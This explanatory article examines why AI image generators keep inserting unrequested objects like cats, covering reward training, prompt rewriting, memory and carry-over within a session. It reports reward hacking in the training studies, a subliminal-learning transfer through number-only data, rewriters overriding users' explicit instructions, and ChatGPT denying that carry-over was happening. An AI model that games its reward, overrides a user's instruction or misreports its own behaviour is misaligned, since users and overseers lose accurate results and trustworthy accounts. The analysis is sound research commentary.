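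One training method, Flow-GRPO, raised the average Human Preference Score (HPS) from 0.310 to 0.367. But the measure of how many artistic styles the pictures covered fell by about three quarters, from 0.179 to 0.044, and the measure for variety in lighting and colour fell from 0.408 to 0.168. Faces also became more alike. The model had learned a look that scored well and used it even when the prompt asked for something else.

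Other methods did less damage. When the researchers added a second reward for matching the prompt, Flow-GRPO kept a style score of 0.133. Another method, SRPO, increased the style score to 0.234 but slightly lowered the HPS score it was supposed to raise. Chen and colleagues' own method had the best style score, 0.253, but they also designed the benchmark, so the result deserves some caution. Research on language models is similarly mixed. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that training on preferences reduces variety, but finds that fine-tuning on examples can correct either too much variety or too little.

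The look that takes over depends on the reward. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive image model, on one reward at a time. Training on a version of HPS produced saturated colours and vivid backgrounds. Training on an object detector reward, which checks that the requested objects are present, produced simple scenes built around those objects. These descriptions come from looking at the pictures, but training on either reward also lowered the model's score on the other.

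Hong and colleagues also found duplicated limbs and distorted objects with every reward they tried. To see why training did not remove these faults, they collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that had an obvious structural fault and one that did not. HPS scored the picture without the fault higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. Such a fault can persist through training without raising the score, so a recurring oddity does not prove that a reward encouraged it.

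### Would a cat raise the score?

Adding a cat makes a picture of a kitchen busier, so it matters whether reward models give higher scores to busy pictures. Two popular ones seem to differ. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of models that fill in missing parts of pictures, found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, colourful scenes with rich detail, while PickScore, also trained on people's choices, gives higher scores to dim, muted scenes with few details. Adding a cat might therefore raise a picture's score from HPSv2 but lower its score from PickScore.

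*Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) argues that people often prefer pictures with more detail than the prompt mentions, and that reward models built to check whether a picture matches its prompt wrongly penalise such pictures. The paper proposes a reward model that does not. This may well produce better images, but it also removes a penalty that would have discouraged an unrequested cat.

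The clearest evidence of added objects comes from Ban and colleagues, who trained a reward model on about five million votes from LMArena's users. When they tuned an image model on this reward alone, it drifted towards what they call "generic embellishment" and sometimes left out things in the prompt. They then added a reward for including everything in the prompt, following an existing recipe. One prompt described children's toys appearing only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The model drew the steam but also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table, presumably because the scoring system recognises a solid horse more easily.

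Unrequested writing is a closer match to the cat than the toy horse is, because the horse's prompt did mention toys. Ban and colleagues added a further reward to discourage extras, then examined 205 of the resulting model's failures and found two recurring problems. One was garbled or unrequested text, which in one picture appeared on a napkin though the prompt had asked for no text. The other was a drift towards photorealism when the prompt had named an illustration style. They don't give a rate for either problem, and they didn't count animals.

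Their reward for avoiding extras uses a checklist. Another model reads each prompt in advance and writes questions, such as whether the background is right and whether the picture is free of prominent things that nobody requested. The model being tuned scores higher when its pictures pass these checks. The researchers first applied the reward to every prompt, but this also removed background detail from pictures that needed some. They got better results by applying it only to prompts that a classifier had labelled as strict, meaning they left little room for additions. The tuned model then beat the original in 64% of comparisons, up from 60%, as judged by a language model.

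Even a system designed to penalize unrequested objects would probably not keep the cat out of the kitchen. About 3,100 of the roughly 10,000 training prompts counted as strict, and the researchers had already removed very short ones. A prompt like "a kitchen" leaves room for the model to add things, so the system might not penalize an added cat.

Nobody seems to have traced a preference for cats from the raters to the finished pictures, but Mannering and colleagues did something similar for attractive faces. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that AI had generated every face, although half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, people tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. This happened whether they were asked to judge image quality or aesthetic preference, though the effect was larger for aesthetic preference.

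To test whether reward models had learned the same bias, the researchers edited 100 photographs, changing one of 40 facial features at a time. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five reward models, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.68. The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the reward model HPS, and a classifier rated the generated faces as more attractive as training went on. The faces also became younger and more often female.

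The same bias could override an explicit instruction. The researchers gave several models the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used HPS to adjust the starting noise of each picture over 20 steps, without changing the models' weights. With one model, PixArt-α, the average attractiveness rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPS was supposed to reflect how well the picture matched the prompt, but its bias towards attractive faces was stronger.

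*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique and found changes that no prompt had requested. PickScore increased the share of pictures that a classifier marked as sexual, by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. HPS and another reward model, ImageReward, changed people's apparent race. Of the pictures that had shown Black people, a classifier labelled more than 80% as White after the change. Because the method searches for a high score one picture at a time, these results show the direction in which the rewards push, but not how much ordinary training would change the pictures.

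Abdel Magid and colleagues also found a tendency that would work against adding a cat. The reward models scored pictures of men and women in various jobs roughly in line with their real shares of American employment, so pictures of the more typical worker scored higher. For text, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a related finding that raters favour answers that were already likely under the original model.

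If the reward includes a bonus for typical pictures, equal to a × log p(x), the formula gives p′(x) proportional to p(x) raised to the power 1 + a/b. If a equals b and only 5% of kitchens have cats, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them reduces that share to about 0.3%. Treating all kitchens as either "cat" or "no cat" is crude, but the direction of the effect is clear. Rewarding typical pictures strengthens features that most pictures already have, such as a certain kind of light. Uncommon features like cats spread only if people like them enough to outweigh this effect.

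### Can one model inherit another's habits?

OpenAI's goblins spread partly because one model's outputs became training examples for another. The same could happen between companies. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes how developers now build training sets from the outputs of closed image models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. One of these sets contains 1.5 million edited pictures from an OpenAI model. If the source model adds cats, a model trained on its pictures could learn to add them too, even if it was never rewarded for doing so.

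According to *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026), somebody can fine-tune a public model on another model's pictures until it imitates their style. If a model inherited the yellow tint that users reported in GPT-4o's pictures, the change should be easy to see by comparing the average colour of its output before and after training on them. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement, so the idea that other models got the tint from GPT-4o remains a guess.

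In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to love cats and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They threw away every reply that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 100,000 of the remaining examples. They used the fine-tuned copy as the text encoder of Qwen-Image, a diffusion model that normally uses the original language model, and left the rest of the image model unchanged.

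The share of pictures that showed cats rose by 8.9 percentage points for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 14.6) and by 5.7 points for "My favorite animal." (0 to 11.5). Colours and artistic styles barely transferred, with increases of at most 0.8 points. Number lists from a model instructed to hate cats also led to more pictures of cats, but the increase was smaller.

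The experiment shows that a habit in a language model can affect the pictures when that model also serves as the text encoder. But all of the prompts asked for an animal without saying which one, so it doesn't show that an encoder can add a cat to a picture of a kitchen. The effect also requires the two language models to share starting weights. The training data contained only numbers, so searching it for the word "cat", as OpenAI searched its own data for creature words, would have found nothing.

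### Has reward training caused cats in any product?

Nobody has shown that training on human approval turned a small preference into a habit in ChatGPT, Gemini or any other named product. The idea is an inference from the formula, a case about words, and experiments in which rewards changed faces, styles and decoration. The explanation first requires that raters prefer rooms with cats, and no published study appears to have measured whether they do.

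Outsiders could test the public reward models by editing cats into a few hundred pictures of kitchens and stations, then comparing the scores with the originals' scores. They could also count the cats an open model draws before and after reward training, using the same prompts and starting noise. To run the second test on a closed product, they would need the developer to provide the version that existed before reward training.

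## What do the chat assistant and its memory add to a request?

When somebody types "a kitchen" into a chat assistant, the language model that rewrites the request may add a cat to the prompt, perhaps because it associates cats with kitchens or because the assistant's memory includes that the user owns a cat. The image model will then usually draw the cat, even if it wouldn't otherwise tend to add one.

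### From the user's words to the final prompt

The language model receives the user's message, the conversation so far, and any saved preferences or remembered facts that the assistant supplies. The company that runs the assistant also gives the model instructions that users don't normally see. The model uses all of this to determine whether to make a picture and what the prompt should say.

OpenAI recommends the Image API for developers who want a single picture from one prompt, according to *Image generation*, a guide to its API. There, developers choose the image model directly. For conversations, OpenAI recommends the Responses API, where a language model calls the image model as a tool. The language model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance", according to OpenAI's documentation for that tool.

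One example in the documentation is a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt clarifies that the otter is wearing the scarf, which was a little ambiguous, but it also adds details that weren't requested, describing both animals as "cute and friendly" and the style as "heartwarming". If the language model added a heartwarming style to most requests for animals, that style would be a motif.

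An instruction such as "no cats" goes through the same step. The language model might copy it into the new prompt, leave it out, or describe an empty platform without mentioning cats. A user who sees a cat in the railway station can't tell from the picture whether the image model failed to follow the instruction or never received it.

### Why rewrite the prompt at all?

Most people write short prompts that leave a lot undecided. OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* advises developers to name the subject, composition, materials, lighting, colours and visual medium. Few people do this when they want a quick picture of a kitchen, so the language model adds these details for them.

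Another reason to expand a short prompt is to make it more like the captions used to train the image model. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3, its 2023 image model, mostly on long captions that another model had written, and a two-word prompt looks very little like them. OpenAI also used rewriting to remove public figures and brands, and to vary the skin tones of the people in the pictures.

Rewriting a prompt doesn't have to produce more cats. In the earlier invented example of cosy rooms, a prompt that didn't mention a cat still produced one 5.4% of the time. If longer captions mentioned 95% of the cats in the training pictures, that rate would fall to 0.7%, so a detailed prompt that didn't mention a cat would rarely produce one.

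But the language model may put the cat in itself. Let q be the probability that the rewritten prompt mentions a cat, and s the probability that the image model draws one when the prompt doesn't. If the image model always draws a cat that the prompt mentions, then

P(cat) = q + (1 − q)s

With s at 0.7%, rewriting produces fewer cats than the short prompt if q is below about 4.7%, and more if q is above that. At q = 50%, half the rooms have a cat, even though the image model hardly ever adds one on its own. So it matters how strongly a rewriter can favour one detail, and the best evidence on that comes from pictures of farms.

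### How a rewriter moved the cows outdoors

*The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI* (Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk, 2025) examines how DALL-E 3 drew dairy and pig farms. The researchers wrote 48 prompts and generated 100 pictures from each, or 4,800 in all. Each picture came from a separate API call with no earlier conversation, so neither session context nor memory could affect the result.

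Half of the prompts included a sentence that OpenAI had suggested for limiting the rewriting. It said that the user was testing very simple prompts and ended with "DO NOT add any detail, just use it AS-IS". The researchers checked the revised prompts to see whether the sentence had worked. They then used a language model to sort the pictures by whether the animals had access to the outdoors or were entirely indoors, and the first author checked its answers by hand.

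| Request | With the usual rewriting | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "A dairy farm" | 100% outdoors | 60% indoors |
| "A pig farm" | 99% outdoors | 96% indoors |
| "A typical dairy farm" | 100% outdoors | 56% indoors |
| "A typical pig farm" | 99% outdoors | 82% indoors |
| What most dairy farms really look like | 94% outdoors | 77% outdoors (rewriting continued) |
| What most pig farms really look like | 91% outdoors | 81% outdoors (rewriting continued) |

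The first four rows isolate the rewriter's effect, because the image model was the same in both columns and the extra sentence stopped the rewriting in at least 99% of cases. DALL-E 3 drew indoor farms most of the time when it received the short prompt, so the rewriter was responsible for most of the shift to the outdoors. One of the rewriter's prompts for a dairy farm described a vast field of green grass with healthy cows grazing under a clear blue sky.

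The last two rows don't show the rewriter's effect on its own, because the extra sentence failed to stop it. But IBTimes UK, which put the 94% in its headline, later gave the 60% as the result of inhibiting the rewriting. Both figures are correct, but they come from different requests.

Those rows do show that a user's explicit instruction can get lost before it reaches the image model. The newsletter visst, in its account of a talk by Sheng, printed the rewritten version of a request for a picture that "accurately represents the reality of what most dairy farms look like". The rewrite sent to the image model described cows grazing on lush grass, clusters of trees and a large red barn with white trim, although the user had never mentioned a barn.

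The study could not establish why the rewritten prompts favored pastures. OpenAI had published one set of instructions for rewriting prompts, but not its full guidelines. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the company may have considered routine farming practices too disturbing to show, but they acknowledge that this is speculation. GPT-4, the language model that rewrote the prompts, might also have learned to associate cows with fields from its training text. The bias would then come from the language model's training data rather than the image model's.

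Prompt rewriting made pictures of dairy farms less accurate for the United States but more accurate for New Zealand. Without rewriting, 4% of the pictures of American dairy farms showed cows on pasture, close to the real figure of under 3%. For New Zealand the share was 29%, although about 99% of dairy cows there have access to pasture. With rewriting, at least 90% of the pictures showed cows on pasture for every country tested.

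In explaining the recurring cats, the size of the effect matters more than its direction. If a rewriter handled cats the way this one handled pastures, nearly every user's kitchen image would include a cat, which would look exactly like a tendency in the image model's weights.

However, the study covers a system that ChatGPT no longer uses. OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT* confirms that the company has retired the official DALL-E option. OpenAI's current image tool still rewrites prompts, but with newer language models and perhaps different instructions, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with them. The new version might not add pastures, or it might tend to add something else that nobody has looked for.

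### When the assistant knows about the cat

Memory can make the same request produce different prompts for different people. Simon Willison, a software developer, gives an example in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025). He gave ChatGPT a photograph of his dog on some gravel and asked it to dress her in a pelican costume. The costume was good, but ChatGPT also added a large blue sign behind the dog reading "Half Moon Bay".

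Willison lives in Half Moon Bay, California, but he hadn't mentioned the town in his request. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it had added the sign to match the photograph's setting and because he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. He told it to "ditch the sign", and the next picture had none.

ChatGPT's explanation is weak evidence on its own, because a language model can produce a plausible reason without access to the real cause. The other evidence is stronger. Willison got ChatGPT to print its summary of his past conversations, which recorded that he was based in Half Moon Bay and was especially fond of pelicans. A sign naming that town is also very unlikely to appear by chance. The photograph might have contained a clue to the location, but memory is the more convincing explanation.

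Willison, drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, writes that ChatGPT at the time kept a detailed summary of the user's earlier conversations and inserted it at the start of each new chat. The language model therefore had the details about the town and the pelicans when it handled the request for a costume, and the image model didn't need any memory of its own.

Suppose a user often asks ChatGPT about their cat's diet, and later asks it for a picture of a kitchen. The summary includes the fact that they have a cat. If the language model mentions a cat in 2% of its rewritten prompts for most people but 30% for this user, the formula above gives cats in about 3% of other people's kitchens and just over 30% of this user's. The cat owner could therefore correctly report a habit that someone else couldn't reproduce with the same prompt.

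A cat is much weaker evidence of memory than the sign, because image models also draw cats for people who have never mentioned one. The cat in the kitchen would be more convincing evidence if it had the same colouring as the user's own cat.

ChatGPT's memory now has more sources than it did in Willison's account. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's Library and connected apps such as Gmail, though the list varies by plan and region. An email from the vet might therefore be enough to put a cat in a picture. According to the same page, ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when this is likely to improve the answer. A request for "my dream kitchen" is presumably more likely to bring up the cat than a request for "a kitchen", but OpenAI gives no examples involving pictures.

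### Does a saved photograph add the cat?

Because of how the feature works, a photograph of a pet cat saved in Images 2.6 is unlikely to be why a cat appears unasked. Ticong explains in *ChatGPT Can Now Turn Photos Into Animated GIFs With Images 2.6* that the user names the photograph and retrieves it in later conversations by typing @ followed by that name. According to ChatGPT's reply to the TechRadar reviewer, it had saved the original photograph of his cat rather than the Halloween versions it had just made, so the Halloween hat shouldn't appear in later pictures of the cat.

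None of the coverage reports a saved animal appearing in a picture without its name in the prompt, but it could happen indirectly. Saving a photograph involves telling ChatGPT about the cat, and memory can draw on that chat. OpenAI also says on its file storage page that ChatGPT may use a person's files and chats to remember details about them if Memory is on. The fact that someone has a cat could therefore reach the language model even if the photograph isn't used.

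### What can a user check or switch off?

Developers who use the Responses API can see the prompt that the language model wrote in a field called revised_prompt, which comes with each picture. If that prompt mentions a cat, the language model supplied it. If the picture has a cat that the prompt doesn't mention, the cat probably came from the image model or from an earlier picture in the conversation.

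To find out which part of the system adds the cats, someone could request "a kitchen" a hundred times in separate conversations, then count how many revised prompts mention a cat and how many pictures contain one. Comparing the two counts would nearly settle the question.

The rewriting is easier to see than to stop. The options that OpenAI lists for the tool, such as size, quality and background, don't include a way to turn it off. Developers can instead use the Image API, which doesn't involve a separate language model of their choosing. But OpenAI's *Images*, the reference page for that API, also lists revised_prompt as an optional field, so the prompt may still have been rewritten when a result doesn't include that field.

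Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) describes another setting developers can try, a "complexity" parameter that controls how much the model plans before it draws and how much it puts in the scene. A low setting might make the model less likely to add a cat, but this is a guess from the description and would need testing on the same prompts at each setting.

People who use ChatGPT itself have less to look at. On a phone they can share the prompt behind a picture as a template, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether the template contains the user's words or the rewritten ones. They have more control over memory:

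- The Memory page, under Settings and then Personalization, has the switch for turning memory off. It may also show a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, which users can correct.
- A list called Sources sometimes appears below a response and shows which chats, files or saved memories contributed to it.
- A temporary chat can run without existing memories, custom instructions or plugins, but only if the user selects "Unpersonalized" before it starts.

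These options all have limits. OpenAI warns that the summary may leave things out and that Sources may not show every factor behind a response, so memory could still be the cause even if no cat appears in either. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but doesn't delete its source. Some accounts have separate switches for chat history and saved memories, and turning off only chat history leaves a saved memory such as "has a cat" in place.

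Deleting the fact completely takes more work. The user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned the cat, then check the summary, other chats, the Library and any connected apps. OpenAI includes archived chats in this list, so deleting a conversation is probably safer than archiving it, although Willison concluded in 2025 that archiving would keep a conversation from influencing later ones.

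Someone who likes memory but doesn't want a cat in their work can use a project with project-only memory. Chats inside the project can refer to each other but not to anything outside it. OpenAI released this in August 2025, three months after Willison asked for something similar.

The best test in ChatGPT for where a cat comes from is an unpersonalised temporary chat. Unlike an ordinary new chat with memory off, it also excludes custom instructions, where a user may well have forgotten writing "I love cats" a year ago. Personal context can easily spoil a test. When Willison asked ChatGPT to work out where a photograph had been taken, he realised that it could use his earlier chats to infer where he lived, and he had to restart the experiment.

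If the cat still appears in several unpersonalised chats, memory is very unlikely to be the cause. The rewriter could still be the cause, because it works on those requests too. Only the revised prompt can show whether the cat comes from the rewriter or the image model. To see that prompt, the user has to repeat the request through the API, where the language model and its hidden instructions may differ from ChatGPT's.

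## Why does an object keep returning within one session?

People often ask for several pictures in one conversation, and the assistant can use the earlier pictures when it makes the next one. An accidental cat in a picture of a kitchen could therefore lead to cats in later pictures of a street and a library, even if the image model and the rewriter rarely add cats on their own.

### How one cat leads to the next

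The most direct way for an object to return is through the earlier picture. In a conversation run through the Responses API, OpenAI's image models can make a new picture or edit an existing one, and by default the model chooses which. If it treats "now a street" as an edit of the kitchen, it starts from a picture with a cat in it. Even a new picture may use the old one as input. In an autoregressive model, for example, the tokens of the earlier picture can come before those of the new one, so the probability of every new token depends on them, and a tabby in the kitchen makes a tabby in the street more likely.

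An edit also keeps whatever the user didn't ask to change. When OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5, it said the model would change only what the user requested and keep the lighting, composition and people's appearance consistent through later edits. OpenAI says Images 2.5 retains more of the details. A model that is better at editing therefore keeps unwanted objects more reliably too, so a user who asks only for a bigger kitchen window should still see the same cat.

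The conversation's text can also bring the cat back, because the user may have complained about it or the assistant may have mentioned it when describing the kitchen. *Severe Context Contamination in GPT-4o Image Generation*, a bug report on OpenAI's forum, describes users leaving the image tool's prompt field empty and still getting pictures that matched the conversation. If they were right, the generator could use the conversation directly. This was an informal test of a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

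Even if the image model receives only the final prompt, the language model that writes the prompts has its previous one in its context. Suppose it wrote "a cosy kitchen in morning light, a tabby asleep on the windowsill". If the user then asks for a street, it might change only the location and keep the tabby.

The cat's appearance can hint at whether it came from an earlier picture or from text. A cat with the same markings in every picture probably came from an earlier picture, because a phrase like "a tabby" doesn't specify the exact markings. If each picture has a different cat, text is the more likely source. The hint is less useful when the prompt describes the cat in detail.

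### The same mechanism keeps characters consistent

Many users want details to carry over from one image to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* gives the example of illustrating a children's book about a young forest hero in a green hooded tunic. The user generates the hero once, then supplies that picture again for the next scene and repeats the details that must stay the same. The guide adds that a phrase such as "same style as before" can carry context, but advises restating important requirements if the results drift.

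With both the book and the unwanted cat, the model receives an earlier picture and a request for a new scene. A request like "now a street" doesn't specify that the hero's tunic should stay or that the cat should go. A model that tends to keep things will therefore keep drawing the cat, and one that tends to drop them will change the hero's clothes between pages.

Users on OpenAI's forum disagreed in 2026 about whether to start a fresh chat. One user, who had developed a fantasy world called Narthmor over many conversations with ChatGPT, objected in *Collection of GPT-image-generator 2.0 issues, bugs, and work-around tips* when others recommended it. This user valued ChatGPT for the places, characters and mood built up in the conversation. The thread's author, who makes both single pictures and series, suggested letting users choose between a one-off prompt and a story prompt.

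### What users found in ChatGPT

The thread's author normally makes about ten pictures from one prompt to see how much they vary. Soon after OpenAI released Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026, the author made five in a row in one ChatGPT session, and they were all nearly the same. Only reloading the page before each attempt produced a different picture. In a second test, the author used five different prompts in one session and concluded that the fifth picture still contained data from the earlier ones.

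Similar pictures don't prove that anything carried over. Another contributor replied that everything identical in the five pictures was in the prompt, including the colour of the rug. *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026) also found that separate runs of one prompt can produce similar compositions and visual elements, although it studied coding agents that draw with programs and other tools, rather than image models. But the prompt doesn't explain why reloading the page helped, since the author used the same prompt before and after.

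The speckled noise in the author's pictures is better evidence. It grew stronger with each new image and ruined the pictures after three to five images. It was even worse when the prompts differed. Users don't ask for speckles and a prompt rewriter is unlikely to add them, so the buildup suggests that the system was feeding earlier pictures back in. Some people saw the pattern in their first picture too, which fits the author's view that the generator created the noise and reuse amplified it.

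Comparisons with the API were less informative. A contributor who only uses the API made six pictures from one prompt and got six different versions in a consistent style. They suspected that the problem came from ChatGPT rather than the image model, but had no matching set from a single ChatGPT session. Another user requested a Mediterranean sunset once through ChatGPT and once through the API and found no real difference, but one picture from each can't show whether either produces repetition.

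Boyuan Chen, a researcher on OpenAI's image team, responded to the complaints about noise. The thread quotes several short replies, including "Yes, we've noticed this issue, working on a fix now!" The quoted replies don't mention repeated objects or explain the cause.

Within days, the thread's author reported that each generation now produced a new picture. Another user still saw the noise getting worse within one chat, even without uploading anything, and wondered whether the fix had yet to reach every account. The author later wrote that the fix had corrected only the carry-over of images and that the noise remained. The claim that the fix made later images independent of earlier ones comes from this user's first post in the thread, not from OpenAI.

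In one session, the author also asked three times for balls in all the colours of the rainbow, excluding red the first time, violet and blue the second, and orange, yellow and pink the third. The author concluded that the system could handle such exclusions and could also forget parts of the conversation. So an earlier request doesn't always affect the next picture, though three pictures are little evidence.

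*Visual Context Persistence in ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a blog post, describes a test run in one session. The writer asked for a cartoon to teach an eleven-year-old about loss aversion, people's tendency to mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains, and then lowered the age step by step to five. The cartoons for ages eleven and ten used investing as their example, and those for nine and below used ice cream. By age five, the cartoon also had a caveboy, a drawing of a brain, and red and green emojis.

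When the writer then raised the age to thirteen, the presenters looked older and the language became harder, but the ice cream and the caveboy stayed. At eighteen, the visual examples were still those for a five-year-old. The result depended on the order of the requests, as one would expect if the ice cream carried over from earlier in the session. If only the stated age mattered, the older teenagers would presumably have got something closer to the investing example.

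This was one session, with no fresh chat about an eighteen-year-old for comparison. When the writer repeated the eighteen-year-old prompt after discussing the problem with ChatGPT, the new version had a much wider range of presenters. ChatGPT's explanation doesn't help, because it had first denied that anything was carrying over.

Complaints continued after the fix. In May, a contributor noticed that ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 Thinking was increasingly using pictures from other sessions as references. In another forum thread, *How to preserve images during edits?*, a user wrote that the text model sometimes "falls in love with one element of the image and won't let go". In *Does Firefly generate new images based off of previous prompts?*, victor_2498 (2025) described unwanted elements also returning in Adobe's image generator when a new prompt resembled earlier ones. An Adobe community manager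 replied that they were unclear on how successive generations use earlier information.

### How long would a run of cats last?

A simple model shows how much difference carry-over can make. Suppose that 10% of pictures have a cat if the previous picture had none, but 80% do if the previous picture had one. These numbers are invented. Let c be the share of pictures with cats in the long run. Cats come either after a cat or after a cat-free picture, so

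c = 0.8c + 0.1(1 − c)

which gives c = 1/3. After any picture with a cat, there is a 20% chance that the next has none, so a run of cats lasts 1/0.2 = 5 pictures on average. A cat-free stretch lasts 1/0.1 = 10, which again makes a third of the pictures cats.

If the first picture in a chat also has a 10% chance of a cat, the chance rises as the session continues:

| Picture in the session | Chance of a cat |
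|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 10 | 32% |

The chance that the first five pictures all have cats is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 4%, compared with 1 in 100,000 if the pictures were independent.

Carry-over also makes remedies hard to judge. Suppose a user responds to each cat with an instruction that has no effect. The next picture will still be cat-free one time in five, and the chance of at least one cat-free picture in the next three is 49%. When one appears, the last instruction the user tried will seem to have worked.

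Pictures from one long chat give a less precise estimate of how often cats appear than the same number of independent pictures. In this example, the chance of a cat is 0.8 after a picture with a cat and 0.1 after a picture without one, so the correlation between one picture and the next is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. An average over 400 pictures from the chat is therefore about as precise as one over 400 × (1 − 0.7)/(1 + 0.7), or roughly 70, independent pictures. It would also come out near 33%, so it would be a poor estimate of the rate in fresh chats, which is 10%.

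The example assumes that only the last picture matters. A real conversation may still contain the older pictures and the messages about them, so a cat could disappear from one picture and then return more than 10% of the time.

### What happens when models work from their own pictures?

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, studied a more extreme kind of carry-over by removing the user. They connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. Each run repeated this 100 times.

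The researchers wrote a search program to find 100 starting prompts that differed as much as possible in meaning. They ran each one at seven settings of LLaVA's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, for 700 runs in all. One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a peace deal. The pictures changed to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and finally to a luxurious room decorated in red.

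Most of the change happened early, and the change from one description to the next levelled off after about 20 rounds. At every temperature, the runs ended far in meaning from where they started. The final pictures repeatedly showed the same sorts of scenes, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors, which Hintze and colleagues call "visual elevator music". They sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups.

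The number 12 is less certain than the convergence. The researchers chose it by finding the point where adding more groups stops helping much, a method that will divide almost any collection into some number of groups. When they analysed each temperature separately, with a seventh as many descriptions, they mostly got between 15 and 20 groups. They take the lower number for the combined set to mean that all the temperatures lead to the same scenes, but it may also show that the method is imprecise. Some groups are also broad, such as natural landscapes and animals in dramatic lighting. None of the group descriptions mentions cats.

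Hintze and colleagues then tried all 16 combinations of four image generators and four describing models, with 40 runs each. The describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, and the image generator for 0.2%. Neither choice explained most of the remaining variation. The pictures again settled on generic scenes. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), which ran a similar loop, found that consecutive pictures generally had a similarity score above 0.75 from the second round on.

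A chat differs from this loop in two ways that affect whether the cat returns. The loop uses the original prompt only for the first picture, while a chat user writes a new request each time and can object to the result. The loop also carries only a short description from one picture to the next, so anything LLaVA leaves out is lost. A chat assistant may reuse the picture itself, which would preserve details the description omits.

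The loop is therefore poor evidence that an accidental object will persist, since the prime minister didn't. But it shows that models working from their own output can drift towards scenes they already tend to produce, and that the model handling the text can affect this drift far more than the model generating the images. If a chat assistant works similarly, a cat would last longer when the language model often associates cats with the kind of scene the user wants.

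### Does a new session help?

Starting a new chat removes the earlier pictures, the messages about them and the rewriter's last prompt. In the two-state example, this lowers the chance of a cat in the next picture from 80% to 10%. Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide* recommended a new chat for every independent picture, and *Visual Context Persistence in ChatGPT Images 2.0* recommends frequent resets for the newer model.

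Starting a new chat loses everything else in the conversation, as the creator of Narthmor pointed out. A user can avoid some of this loss by branching the chat, which *How to preserve images during edits?* suggests when pictures start to drift. Branching from a message before the first cat should keep the earlier work and leave out the cat. The forum thread on Images 2.0 suggests asking ChatGPT to summarize the important points, then pasting the summary into a new conversation. The summary may well describe the cat, so it helps to read it before pasting.

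### Finding the source

To find out which part of the system is responsible, a user can run the same prompt in several settings and compare how often the cat appears. The prompt should be neutral, such as "a railway station", and shouldn't mention cats even to forbid them, because the word itself might affect the picture. The four settings are:

1. **The old session.** Branch the chat just after a picture with a cat and make one picture in each branch. Making them all in one branch would let each new picture influence the next.
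2. **New sessions with memory on.** Make one picture in each new chat.
3. **New sessions with memory off.** Use unpersonalised temporary chats, again with one picture in each.
4. **An API without rewriting.** Send exactly the same words straight to the image model, with no earlier conversation.

It is best to alternate between the settings on the same day, in case the company changes the product halfway through. With 40 pictures in each, the results might look like this invented example:

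| Setting | Pictures with a cat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old session | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| New session, memory on | 11 of 40 | 28% |
| New session, memory off | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| API | 3 of 40 | 8% |

The drop from 65% to 28% is the effect of the session, and it is too large to plausibly be chance. The drop from 28% to 10% suggests that memory contributes too, but with only 40 pictures in each setting the evidence is borderline, so it would be worth making more before deleting anything. The difference between 10% and 8% is a single picture, so this test gives no sign that the rewriter adds cats. The remaining 8% would come from the image model. If all four rates were close to 65%, the image model would be the most likely cause and starting a new chat would not help.

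The API setting is the hardest to get right because OpenAI's GPT image models don't return a revised prompt through the Image API, so the user can't confirm that the prompt went through unchanged. A forum contributor says that image models in the API don't alter prompts, but gives no evidence. Running an open model on one's own computer removes this doubt, but it tests a different image model.

If the session is the cause, a developer can use OpenAI's Responses API to find out which part of it matters. The API lets developers refer back to particular responses or images, so they can build one conversation that includes the picture of the cat but no mention of it in the text, and another that mentions the cat but includes no picture. They can also set the "action" option to "generate", which stops the model from treating the request as an edit. If the cats disappear at that setting, the model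 was probably editing the old picture. If they continue, the developer can check the revised prompts to see whether the language model is still adding them.

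## How often do models draw what the prompt forbids?

"A railway station with no cats" is a negated prompt. It differs from a negative prompt, which is a separate input that some systems offer for naming what to avoid. In tests from late 2026, image models with public weights often drew the forbidden object anyway, while three commercial models mostly left it out when the prompt used a plain "no" or "without". Nobody seems to have tested forbidding something that the model was already adding unasked.

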